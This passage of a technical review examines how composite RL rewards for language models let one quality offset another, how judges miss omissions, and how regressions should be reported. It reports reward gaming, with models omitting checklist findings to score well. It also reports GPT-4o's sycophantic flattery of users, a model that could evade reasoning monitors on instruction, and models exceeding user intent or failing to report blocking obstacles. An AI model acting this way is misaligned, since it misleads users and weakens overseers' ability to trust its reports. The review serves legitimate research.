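where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A small separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the text it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these probabilities and the gate $g$ is 1. If any claim falls short, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and $g$ is 0. The other two terms are the share of searches that found something relevant and a small penalty for each search.

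Suppose the model makes three relevant searches, and its claims average 0.9 when all of them pass:

| Final answer | All claims supported? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 1.61 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.61 |
| Correct | No | −0.09 |

Under the gate, a wrong answer with good citations scores higher than a correct one with a single unsupported claim. Accuracy and faithfulness still rose together until they levelled off at around step 800. Without the gate, 12.8 percent of claims lacked support, and removing the added score for faithfulness as well raised this to 28.5 percent.

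The new reward could have encouraged omissions, because a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to fail. That doesn't seem to have happened much. Physicians had listed the claims a good answer to each of 800 questions should contain, and the F1 score for overlap with their lists rose from 65.1 before reinforcement learning to 82.6 with the new reward. With the answer-only reward, it was 58.7.

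The faithfulness reward also improved safety. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which the team scored with its own grading scale, the answer-only reward raised accuracy by 9.5 points but left safety almost unchanged. Safety was 13.2 points higher with the faithfulness reward than with the answer-only reward.

GPT-5.5 also judged which claims were unsupported. Two physicians checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 91 percent, but they accepted claims that required one step of medical inference more often than GPT-5.5 did.

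In this case the judge could detect the error, and anyone who read the five grades separately would have noticed it. Omissions can be harder to detect because judges may disagree about what a missing item means.

### Findings that a checklist leaves out

Radiologists distinguish between writing "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) and not mentioning effusion. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on that distinction.

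Researchers trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model, the judge, then read one sentence from a radiology report and decided from the checklist alone whether the sentence was true. The checklist model earned a reward when the judge's decision matched the label for that X-ray. During training, a program marked every unmentioned finding as absent before the judge saw the checklist, so leaving a finding out earned the same reward as correctly ruling it out.

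The untrained model listed 10.4 of the 12 findings on average. After training, the models from three separate runs listed 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9.

To measure progress, the researchers used pairs of X-rays whose labels differed only on the finding in the sentence. Their score is the share of sentences that the judge accepts for the matching X-ray, plus the share it rejects for the other one, minus 1. A judge that ignores the checklist scores 0. They scored the same saved checklists in two formats, as the model wrote them and with the blanks entered as absent:

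| Judge | Gain from training, as written | Gain, blanks entered as absent |
|---|---|---|
| The judge used in training | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| MedGemma, an independent medical model | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |

In the format used in training, the training judge's scores show nearly twice as much progress as MedGemma's, but with the checklists as written, MedGemma's show nearly twice as much as the training judge's. Neither judge's own change is clearly larger than chance, but the two changes differ by 6.2 points (95 percent interval 2.0 to 10.5), and by 7.7 points on new patients. The training format also puts the findings in a fixed order, but most of the difference came from the entered absences.

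Eight judges varied widely in how they treated findings that the checklist left blank. The researchers collected correct denials of such findings, such as "no pleural effusion" for a patient without one. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1 percent of these denials, the training judge 64 percent, MedGemma 79 percent and Phi-4-mini 97 percent. Marking the blank findings as absent raised acceptance to at least 97 percent for every judge except Gemma-3-4B. But those judges then accepted about 90 to 97 percent of the false denials, where the patient did have the finding.

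Training did improve the model's score on new patients, by 12.6 points, under a simple rule that compares the sentence with the checklist and always counts a blank as absent. The labels came from software that reads radiology reports, so the gain is in agreement with those reports, not with a radiologist's reading of the image.

The researchers then penalized omissions by subtracting a quarter of the share of findings left blank, so a checklist with six blanks lost 0.125. All three new runs produced complete checklists, but no judge detected a larger gain. False alarms, meaning rejections of sentences that match the label, rose less than before according to the training judge and more than before according to the simple rule. The penalty made the checklists complete but not more accurate, because a model can fill in every line by guessing.

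### Judges that miss what isn't there

Fox and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when something is missing from a clinical note, which, unlike a checklist, has no known number of items. They built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one error. In 298 copies they removed the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered something.

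They then compared eight judge designs, which varied in three ways. The judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked that nothing important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. And it answered once, or eight times with the results combined. Four of the eight are shown here:

| Judge design | Ranks the complete note above one with an addition or alteration | Ranks it above one with an omission | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
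|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first two columns of numbers give the probability of ranking a pair correctly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across all eight designs, this probability ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Asking the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes of every kind, including a third of the complete ones.

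Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text for the judge to point to. The best judge design did somewhat better when the missing fact was critical (0.683) but was close to guessing (0.526) when the note restated the fact elsewhere. For instance, a note might omit an examination finding but still refer to it in the diagnosis.

Two of the designs showed the same gap with a judge from the Gemini family, although one design could flag about a fifth of the notes with omissions with few false alarms. Doctors may not have this gap. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors.

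The remedy was to have the judge list the facts that the transcript establishes and then check whether each is in the note, which replaces one vague question with many specific ones. A version that used separate calls for these steps caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single prompt that asked for the same steps caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent, at about a tenth of the cost. That prompt had done little better than chance (0.549) when the judge had no room to reason before answering, so the instructions alone weren't enough.

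Both methods still miss most omissions. On ten notes, though, the version with separate calls and the best ordinary judge gave opposite results, and a physician who didn't know which method had produced which result agreed with the separate-call version every time.

Listing facts made the results worse in Asgari's experiment, where GPT-4 extracted them before writing the note. A fact missing from that list was probably missing from the note too. The list here is used after the first draft, so a fact missing from it only leaves one omission undetected. Hossain and colleagues also use a list at this stage. Their method extracts medical concepts from the transcript, finds those missing from the draft, and tells a model to add them with supporting quotations. It raised recall in every condition they tested, by up to about 7 points.

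### Learning from what doctors include

A complete list of facts can be long, and much of it doesn't belong in a summary. OmitEHR uses doctors' past choices to decide what to include. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes, and had a language model mark which sentences the doctor's own summary reflected. They then trained a small model to predict those marks. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the record, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100. Any of those sentences that the summary doesn't cover are possible omissions.

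Two clinicians reviewed ten candidates per summary for 25 patients, without knowing which method produced them. At least one of the clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten candidates, compared with 3.3 from a method that had a language model rate the importance of every sentence. OmitEHR also cost about a sixth as much, at 3 to 13 cents per summary.

The review shows how often OmitEHR's warnings were right, but not how many omissions it missed. Doctors' summaries are also an imperfect guide. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from public datasets with their transcripts and found at least one important discrepancy in every note. Most of the discrepancies in the larger set were missing facts. A model trained on doctors' summaries may learn to overlook whatever doctors usually leave out. One doctor's lapse should matter little, though, because the model learns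 from thousands of decisions.

### Trusting a total when the judge can't see an error

A composite score from an ordinary judge isn't reliable evidence about omissions, and training on it could make omissions more common. In the MedAgent-R1 results, reading the separate grades was enough to find the problem. But if the judge can't detect omissions, its completeness grade is no more reliable than the composite score.

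Suppose a reward penalizes inventions and omissions equally, and the model is deciding whether to include a fact that has probability $p$ of being right. Suppose also that an invention raises the chance of a penalty by 80 percentage points, while an omission raises it by only 10, about the gap that Fox and colleagues measured for yes-or-no judges that also check completeness. As with the unequal penalties in Tencent's KuaFu, the model should include the fact only if

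$$p > \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

If the judge detected both errors equally well, the threshold would be 0.5. Although the designers chose equal weights, training would teach the model to leave out facts it is 85 percent sure of. With the better single prompt, whose gap is about 31 points, the threshold would be 0.72.

Omissions might still become rarer if training made the model better at the whole task, as the improved prompts did for GPT-4. The composite wouldn't show whether that had happened, so doctors or a method like those of Fox and Lin would have to check separately. Both teams tested their methods on finished text, not as training rewards, and a model trained against such a method could learn which omissions the method misses.

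Raising the weight on completeness would help only where the judge has some ability to detect the omission. It would also increase the penalties for complete notes that the judge wrongly flags. When the note restates the fact elsewhere, the judge is close to guessing, so a larger weight would mostly add noise.

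## What happens when the reward is built differently

When a reward is a sum, gains on other criteria can still offset a loss in faithfulness, even if faithfulness is given more criteria or a higher weight. Several newer methods change how training uses the scores to limit or prevent this. It is often hard to tell whether they succeed, because many of the papers report a higher total as their main result.

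### Normalizing each reward separately

When GRPO trains on a sum of rewards, it compares only the totals. An answer's advantage, which sets how strongly the update favors it, is its distance from the group's average divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the totals vary. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward separately and add the results afterwards:

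$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

Suppose a model writes four summaries of a document, and two equally weighted rewards give 1 or 0 for coverage and for faithfulness:

| Summary | Coverage | Faithfulness | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
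|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats the faithful summary and the two unfaithful ones alike. GDPO favors the faithful one because faithfulness is rarer in this group, so its reward has a smaller standard deviation, and dividing by that magnifies the difference. Rare failures are magnified in the same way. An error that appears in one of 16 answers counts about twice as much as one that appears in half of them, which could help against rare but serious errors that have their own reward.

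But the unfaithful summaries A and C still have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. GDPO guarantees only that rewards that vary within the group contribute on a similar scale. It also doesn't always distinguish between different mixtures of rewards. Liu and colleagues describe three answers in which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. When the rewards have equal weights, their normalized values cancel exactly, and the model learns nothing from the group under either method.

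The method needs no extra judging, and it usually beat GRPO in their experiments. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
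| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy, but all three models still ended below their accuracy before training. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many of the 7B model's responses were too long. A gate that rewarded short responses only if they were correct helped more. With the gate, the 7B model's accuracy was 57.7 percent under GDPO and 53.3 percent under ordinary GRPO. Under GDPO with the gate, 12.3 percent of its responses were too long.

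The coding experiments added a reward for programs that compile and run without crashing. On the CodeContests benchmark, this cut the share of faulty programs under GDPO from 13.2 to 2.5 percent, while the share of tests passed stayed at about 66 percent. On TACO, it cut faulty programs from 36.2 to 28.0 percent, but the share of tests passed fell from 48.4 to 45.1 percent. With the same three rewards, GRPO produced 3.9 percent faulty programs on CodeContests and 30.0 percent on TACO, so most of the improvement came from including the error in the reward rather than from using GDPO.

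GDPO did much worse in a separate test. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) used it to train a model of about 30 billion parameters on correctness, reasoning quality and brevity. With equal weights, average length fell from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens and accuracy fell from 71.1 to 55.9 percent. When correctness had 25 times the weight of each of the other two rewards, accuracy was 70.0 percent. Designers evidently still have to choose the weights when they normalize the rewards separately.

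### When splitting a composite costs little

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, offer a theorem on how much of the total a developer gives up by optimizing separately normalized rewards. It makes four assumptions: the training objective changes smoothly with the model's parameters, the noise in the estimated updates is bounded, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model makes a limited number of nested tool calls. The loss is then at most

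$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2G}\sum_{k<k'} w_k w_{k'}\,|\text{Cov}(r_k, r_{k'})| + \frac{K-1}{G}\,\sigma^2_{\text{norm}}$$

where $K$ is the number of rewards, $G$ is the number of answers in a group, and $\sigma^2_{\text{norm}}$ measures how far the separately normalized advantages differ from the joint ones. The covariance is zero when two rewards are unrelated.

In a simulation, splitting the reward kept 83.1 percent of the best joint score when the rewards conflicted, 94.4 percent when they were unrelated, and 99.8 percent when they rose and fell together. This matches intuition but does not fit the formula very well, because the formula's first term is smallest for unrelated rewards and grows when rewards are strongly related in either direction.

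The formula also implies that the loss disappears as groups get larger. This seems doubtful, because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the rewards' relative weights at any group size. The theorem also concerns only the total reward, so a split that preserves 99.8 percent of the total could still lower faithfulness while raising coverage.

### Training on the lowest score

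Another way to stop one quality from making up for another is to reward only the worst one. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, scored each summary from 0 to 1 on four qualities and used the lowest score as the reward:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{coherence}}, r_{\text{consistency}}, r_{\text{fluency}}, r_{\text{relevance}})$$

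Consistency here means agreement with the source. This only makes sense if the scores are comparable, and the team used one scoring model, UniEval, for all four qualities. They also tried gradient projection, which computes an update for each quality and removes any part that would work against another quality's update.

The minimum protects the weakest quality but not the others. Suppose a summary scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.70 for coverage, and training changes both to 0.75. The reward rises from 0.70 to 0.75 even though faithfulness has fallen by 0.20. A plain sum would have fallen from 1.65 to 1.50, discouraging this category regression, which the minimum rewards.

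These are the results for one model on summaries of US legislation:

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Sum of the rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of the losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
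| Gradient projection | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

With the summed rewards, fluency collapsed and the average fell too. If the model had been successfully trading fluency for the other qualities, the average would have risen. Summing the four training losses instead of the rewards should produce nearly the same updates, yet it improved every quality and came within 0.01 of the new methods. The KL penalty may explain the difference. Four added rewards are about four times as large relative to a single penalty, so the model was freer to drift. The plain sum may have failed here mainly because nobody rescaled it.

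UniEval produced both the rewards and these scores, but the team also checked the summaries in other ways. Three people with experience of government documents rated summaries of ten bills, and training on the lowest score raised all four of their ratings, including attribution to the source (from 3.81 to 4.17). On news articles, though, a separate metric, QuestEval, fell from 0.594 to 0.555 while the UniEval average rose from 0.867 to 0.885. QuestEval penalizes both unsupported content and omissions, and the summaries had become shorter, so the model may have been leaving more out.

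### Training on one category at a time

Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sorts HealthBench criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training uses only the criteria in one category $C_m$:

$$r_m = \frac{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k c_k}{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k}$$

During the accuracy stage, completeness can't make up for a false claim. But the completeness stage gives accuracy no weight, so nothing in the reward stops the model from losing what it has just learned.

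Alternating training beat the weighted sum for all four model sizes, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also took about half as long per step. The order of the categories mattered, so Lan tried each category on a fifth of the data before every stage and continued with the best one. This raised the score from 0.712 to 0.738 but increased training time by about a fifth. The search still chose every category three times in 15 stages, so it changed only the order.

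Lan explains the gains with a theorem that the average of several category rewards varies less from answer to answer than the reward for any one category. In the experiments, the variance was 0.10 for the total and 0.16 to 0.20 for single categories. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a difference in scale. Less variation would weaken the signal only if the judge's random errors didn't shrink too.

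The main comparison uses overall scores from the same judge that gave the rewards. When smaller judges gave the rewards, a larger model from the same family still rated alternating training one to three points higher on a 100-point scale. An overall gain that small could easily hide a loss in one of the five categories.

### Limits on the error rate

A developer may care less about the exact weight on faithfulness than about keeping unfaithful summaries below some limit. Constrained training subtracts $\lambda E$ from the reward, where $E$ is the error rate, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each batch:

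$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(E - c)\right)$$

Here $c$ is the limit and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If the limit is 10 percent, the error rate is 30 percent and $\eta$ is 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.1. It keeps rising until the model meets the limit, then falls if the error rate drops below the limit. In effect, the algorithm searches for a weight so the designer doesn't have to guess one. If the process converges, the average error rate meets the limit.

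The earlier example of the cautious, thorough and balanced policies shows why a limit on the average can be the wrong limit to set. If average faithfulness must be at least 0.4, the thorough policy scores highest when the multiplier is below 1 and the cautious policy when it is above 1. Training would switch back and forth between them, and a mix with 40 percent cautious summaries would meet the limit exactly. Readers who need at least 0.4 on both qualities could use none of those summaries, though the balanced policy would suit them.

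A limit can also cover too broad a category. The wrong drug doses in the first section's example add at most 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a 10 percent limit on unfaithful summaries might never catch them. A separate limit on wrong doses would catch them, but rare errors give a weak signal. At an error rate of 1 percent, a batch of 256 answers contains two or three errors on average, so chance would move the multiplier more than real progress would.

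### Priorities instead of weights

Jang and colleagues rank the qualities and let a model work on a lower one only after it has dealt with those above it. They first train specialist models, each on a different reward. A student model then writes an answer, and the method checks the answer's qualities in order of priority. The first one that falls short decides which specialist teaches the student:

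$$k^* = \min\{i : \text{the answer falls short on quality } i\}$$

The student learns to match that specialist's word-by-word probabilities on the answer it has just written. An answer falls short on correctness if it is wrong, and on qualities with continuous scores if it scores below the group's average. If the answer passes every check, the student does not change.

A brevity specialist might still push the student towards worse reasoning. If its correction $d$ points against the correction $c$ of a higher-priority specialist, the method removes the opposing part:

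$$d' = d - \frac{\min(\langle d, c\rangle, 0)}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\,c$$

This is a local adjustment, and Jang and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees the ranking overall.

They tested five qualities on competition problems that were not in the training data. The table shows how much of the best specialist's improvement each method kept, so 0 is the starting model and a negative number is a loss:

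| Method | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 91% | 89% | −7% | −2% | 28% |
| Other rewards only if correct | 57% | 56% | 3% | 31% | 25% |
| GDPO, correctness × 25 | −26% | 6% | −36% | 36% | 46% |

The method best protected the two qualities its designers ranked highest. Verification, meaning how well the model checks its work, ranked third and ended slightly below its starting level, a risk the designers had accepted. The lead in accuracy, 91 percent against 57 percent of the best specialist's gain, is about 1.4 percentage points because that gain was only about 4 points. That difference comes from one training run per method.

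Strict priorities can leave the student with little training signal on the lower-priority qualities. If 75 percent of answers are correct and, independently, half are above average on each of the next three qualities, only about 9 percent of answers pass the first four checks and reach the fifth. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each of the four specialists has to be trained separately and then score the student's answers during its training.

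### Credit that depends on prerequisites

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* addresses a narrower kind of compensation. An answer can earn credit for using evidence well even if the evidence is false. The paper's method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph for each rubric that shows which criteria depend on which others. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

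$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product covers the criterion's prerequisites and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives when prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence but only 0.1 for a strong prerequisite, that the facts are right. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

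The adjusted scores then enter a weighted sum, so unrelated criteria can still make up for the false facts. GEAR withholds full credit from a criterion only when that criterion's own prerequisites fail. It also reduces penalties when their prerequisites fail, so if the graph is badly drawn, an answer could be penalized less for one error because it also made another.

The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores, with three runs each. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

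| Method | Medical | Writing | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Strict gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

Strict gates did worse than the plain sum, probably because a single mistake by the judge can remove all the credit that depends on it. When people judged the prerequisite to be met, strict gates kept only 23 percent of the credit, while GEAR kept 65 percent. But gates aren't always a mistake. Chen and colleagues' medical model made far fewer unsupported claims with a gate, and ProRubric's strict groups did about as well as partial credit.

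More than half of GEAR's gain came from better criteria and didn't require a new way of combining scores. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria themselves and using an ordinary sum raised the average over both trained models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. GEAR adds modest overhead: one graph per rubric and about 4 milliseconds per answer.

In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from the model trained on the summed reward in 73 percent of the pairs where they chose a winner. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct. The main scores are totals, so they don't show whether false claims or omissions became less common.

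*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist with strict prerequisites for image generation. If a picture has no dog, for example, a question about the dog's color automatically counts as failed. The researchers used GDPO to combine this checklist with a score for visual appeal. On one model, training for appeal alone lowered faithfulness to the prompt by 1.1 percent, and training for faithfulness alone lowered appeal by 2.5 percent. Training for both raised faithfulness by 10.5 percent and appeal by 3.5 percent. Strict prerequisites may work better here because it is easier to judge whether a picture contains a dog than whether a medical claim is well supported. The researchers tested on new prompts, but they measured the results with the same scores they had used as rewards.

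### Changing the rubric at every step

If the rubric never changes, a model can learn one cheap trick and use it in every answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria at each training step. All the answers in a group face the same remaining criteria:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being removed independently, all three are removed 12.5 percent of the time. Removing them as a block with the same probability raises that to 50 percent.

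Dropout doesn't prevent compensation, because on average it leaves the relative value of the criteria unchanged. It adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two answers are each 6 points ahead, one because of a single 6-point criterion and the other because of six 1-point criteria. With half the criteria removed at random, both lead by 3 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, while the second's is usually between 2 and 4.

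That should discourage tricks aimed at one criterion, but it also weakens the signal from a decisive criterion, such as telling a patient to call an ambulance. The 600 training steps went through the prompts only about 1.3 times, so a criterion that applied to just one prompt might never have counted.

Yang and colleagues trained on one set of medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench's criteria, with a stronger judge than the one used in training. The overall scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. The others are the percentage of criteria met at step 600:

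| Model and share removed | Overall | Clinical | Context awareness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 28.2 | 50.2 | 31.3 | 35.4 |
| 8B, 30% | 29.2 | 53.6 | 33.8 | 37.6 |
| 8B, 50% | 30.1 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 35.9 |
| 4B, none | 23.2 | 44.5 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| 4B, 30% | 23.9 | 44.4 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| 4B, 50% | 26.2 | 48.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |

For the larger model, scores were higher in every category with dropout. For the smaller one, removing 30 percent raised the overall score by 0.7 points while context awareness fell by 7.3 points. Each setting was run only once, so that fall could be chance, but the overall score alone would not have revealed it.

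With 60 percent of the criteria removed, the 8B model scored slightly lower overall than without dropout. The plain sum did about as well as dropout if training stopped at the right time: the 8B model peaked at 31.2 around step 240 without dropout, and at 31.5 with half the criteria removed. Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. It needs no extra judging, while finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much per word.

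### Checking the judge where it is likely to fail

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) corrects the judge instead. The rubric in its experiment rewarded clinical notes for documenting vital signs, so the judge overrated notes with plausible values that nobody had mentioned in the consultation. Developers can recalibrate such a judge by comparing its scores with a more reliable reference on a sample of notes. But only 1.6 percent of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of 100 of them would include about two such notes.

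Envelope sampling selects notes that are more likely to expose the problem. It starts with notes from a model optimized for the original judge, then discards some so that the rest follow a chosen distribution. The extra work is writing the discarded notes and getting reference scores for the rest.

Recalibrating on either kind of sample made the notes more complete. With ordinary samples, invented vital signs became more common and overall quality fell. With envelope samples, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, and quality rose slightly, from 0.651 to 0.658. The drop in inventions is small, but it matters that completeness rose without an increase in them. The method can correct only errors that the reference detects.

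### What the tests can show

The strongest tests count errors that the training reward didn't score, or at least rely on criteria and a judge not used in training. By that standard, Rubric Dropout and envelope sampling have the most relevant evidence, followed by Ryu and colleagues' expert ratings.

| Design | Results by category | Independent of the training reward? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Accuracy, length, faulty programs | No, but tested on new problems |
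| Lowest score | Four qualities of summaries | Partly: expert ratings and QuestEval |
| Alternating categories | None, only an overall score | Partly: a larger judge in one test |
| Priorities | Five qualities of reasoning | No, but tested on new problems |
| Prerequisite graphs | None, only totals and preferences | Partly: other judges and people |
| Rubric Dropout | Types of medical and science criteria | Yes: other criteria and a stronger judge |
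| Envelope sampling | Invented vital signs | Yes: counted separately |

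## How results should be reported so that a regression can be seen

Readers can't tell from Lan's overall scores whether the medical model became less accurate, whatever reward was used to train it. That is a reason to change how results are reported even if the reward stays the same. Developers who publish the separate scores can often spot a regression without knowing its cause. Publishing them takes little extra work, because a composite reward usually starts out as separate scores. Yet Kadam's review of code studies found that few researchers do it.

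A better report doesn't improve the model, of course. It gives someone the chance to object before release.

### Splitting the results

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately by type of case or type of error, and a developer usually needs both. In the earlier summarization example, the wrong drug doses would have been visible in separate results for documents that contain a dose, but not in a table that split errors into inventions and omissions.

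In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed reporting such results in a standard short document called a model card. It accompanies a model and covers the model's purpose, how its developers tested it, and how well it works for different groups and conditions. OpenAI publishes longer "system cards" about safety. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on topics including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), health, hallucinations and deceiving users.

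Cards like these can show a gain and a problem side by side. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but that when researchers told it to, it could evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in the opening summary of the GPT-5.6 card that the model went beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

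A card needs to include the previous version's results on the same cases, scored by the same judge, to reveal a regression. If the judge has changed, the developers have to score the old answers again with the new one. They should also publish raw counts, since the share of false claims can fall while the number of false claims per answer rises.

### Cases that flip

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

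| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent because 100 answers change from wrong to right and 60 change from right to wrong. The same two accuracy figures could occur with any number of right-to-wrong changes from 0 to 160.

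Negative flips matter because people learn what they can trust a model with. Someone who has stopped checking a task that the old version always got right probably won't notice when the new version gets it wrong.

The number of errors in a category changes by its negative flips minus its positive flips (from wrong to right), so negative flips don't always mean that one kind of error has become more common. If the 60 negative flips are spread over many categories, each category may still have improved. But if 40 of them involve drug doses and only 5 dose questions flipped the other way, there are 35 more dose errors than before.

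Chance also produces flips, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, comparing two runs of that model would show about 9 percent negative flips. Developers should run the old version twice and report how often its answers differ between the two runs.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

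OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but made-up numbers show how this could happen:

| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback | Primary signal alone | Primary + 0.5 × feedback |
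|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Agreeable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

The primary signal keeps its weight of 1, but adding the feedback is enough to make the agreeable answer score highest. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It also suspects that other changes in the update contributed, including those to memory and training data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested individually.

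The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, also seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both, so the A/B test was poor evidence that the new signal was harmless.

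Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. That is easier to see in hindsight, since testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so splitting up the existing scores wouldn't have revealed the problem. Developers depend on people who use the model to notice problems that no one has thought to measure, so the report should include those people's comments and explain any decision to override them. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good, and to list known limitations when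 it announces smaller updates.

### A regression that OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported a regression more openly in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

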